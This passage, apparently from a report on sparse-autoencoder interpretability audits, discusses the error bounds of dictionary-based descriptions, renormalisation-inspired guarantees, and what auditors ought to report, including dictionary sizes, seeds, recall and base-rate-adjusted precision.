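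This method has no dictionary and so no dictionary size. Its descriptions can be as broad or as narrow as words allow. The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variance in large models. But the descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training doesn't make these less frequent. Broad claims about a text's theme are more often right than specific ones, so an auditor still has to consider the level of detail when deciding how much of a description to believe.

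### Guarantees for a stated level of detail

Tests on labelled cases only show how well a dictionary did on those cases. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want descriptions that come with a stated level of detail and a limit on how much the omitted details could matter. They draw on renormalisation, a framework from physics for replacing a detailed description with a coarser one that makes the same large-scale predictions. For example, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

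Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the finest detail that a network has learned to resolve from the finest detail that a researcher's tool can show, which depends partly on dictionary size. A good tool may leave out distinctions that the network makes, but it shouldn't invent finer ones. A dictionary is therefore too large if it makes finer distinctions than the network does, although nobody yet knows how to measure where a network's own distinctions end. Greenspan and colleagues also doubt that the number of latents is the right scale, and expect the natural scale to combine several quantities.

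Their paper is a research agenda, and a rough calculation shows how far current SAEs are from such a guarantee. Suppose that a later part of the model takes a weighted sum of the activation, with weights $u$. The part that the SAE leaves out can change this sum by at most

$$|u \cdot (x - \hat{x})| \le \lVert u \rVert\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$$

The BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B described earlier explains 72% of the variance, so the part it leaves out is typically about 53% (the square root of 0.28) as long as the activation itself, measured from the average activation. A guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which the omitted part could contribute more than half of the largest value that an activation of that length can produce. The usual effect is probably much smaller.

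### What an auditor should report

Without a guarantee, readers of an audit need enough information to judge whether another dictionary would have given a different answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence based on partial understanding as one risk of interpretability, and an audit that reports one latent from one dictionary runs this risk.

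The report should therefore give every dictionary size the auditor tried, the L0 of each, and the number of seeds. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) shows that these can matter a lot. It tested 15 dictionaries for one model, with three sizes, three sparsity levels and some extra seeds. In every dictionary, the chosen direction influenced the model more than a random direction did. But only two dictionaries beat a simple baseline, the difference between two average activations, so a researcher with a single dictionary could have reported either a success or a failure. Dictionaries that differed only in their seed gave results up to 18.4 percentage points apart.

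Auditors should also report the criterion they used to choose the dictionary size. Yeo and colleagues compared four sizes, from 320 to 2,560 latents, for one of their models of intensive-care patients. Explanations from the 640-latent dictionary were the most faithful to the model, but those from the 1,280-latent dictionary agreed best with clinical knowledge.

To measure a latent's recall, an auditor needs labelled cases collected without using that latent. Otherwise the cases will resemble those on which it already fires. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores each latent by precision and recall against known features in artificial data, and an auditor can do the same with labelled texts. The number of cases also matters, because a latent that fires on all of 100 cases could still have a true miss rate as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

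Precision depends on how common the concept is. In the example with 40 latents, a test set of 1,000 texts that contain the concept and 1,000 that don't would produce about four false alarms, for a precision of 99.6%. In real use, where one text in a thousand contains the concept, precision would be 20%. An auditor should report the false-positive rate on ordinary text and use it to calculate precision.

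If the auditor finds no latent for a concept, they should also report how rare a concept would have to be for the dictionary to miss it. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has 12 million live latents, the absence of a latent for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would be almost no evidence about whether the model represents that concept.
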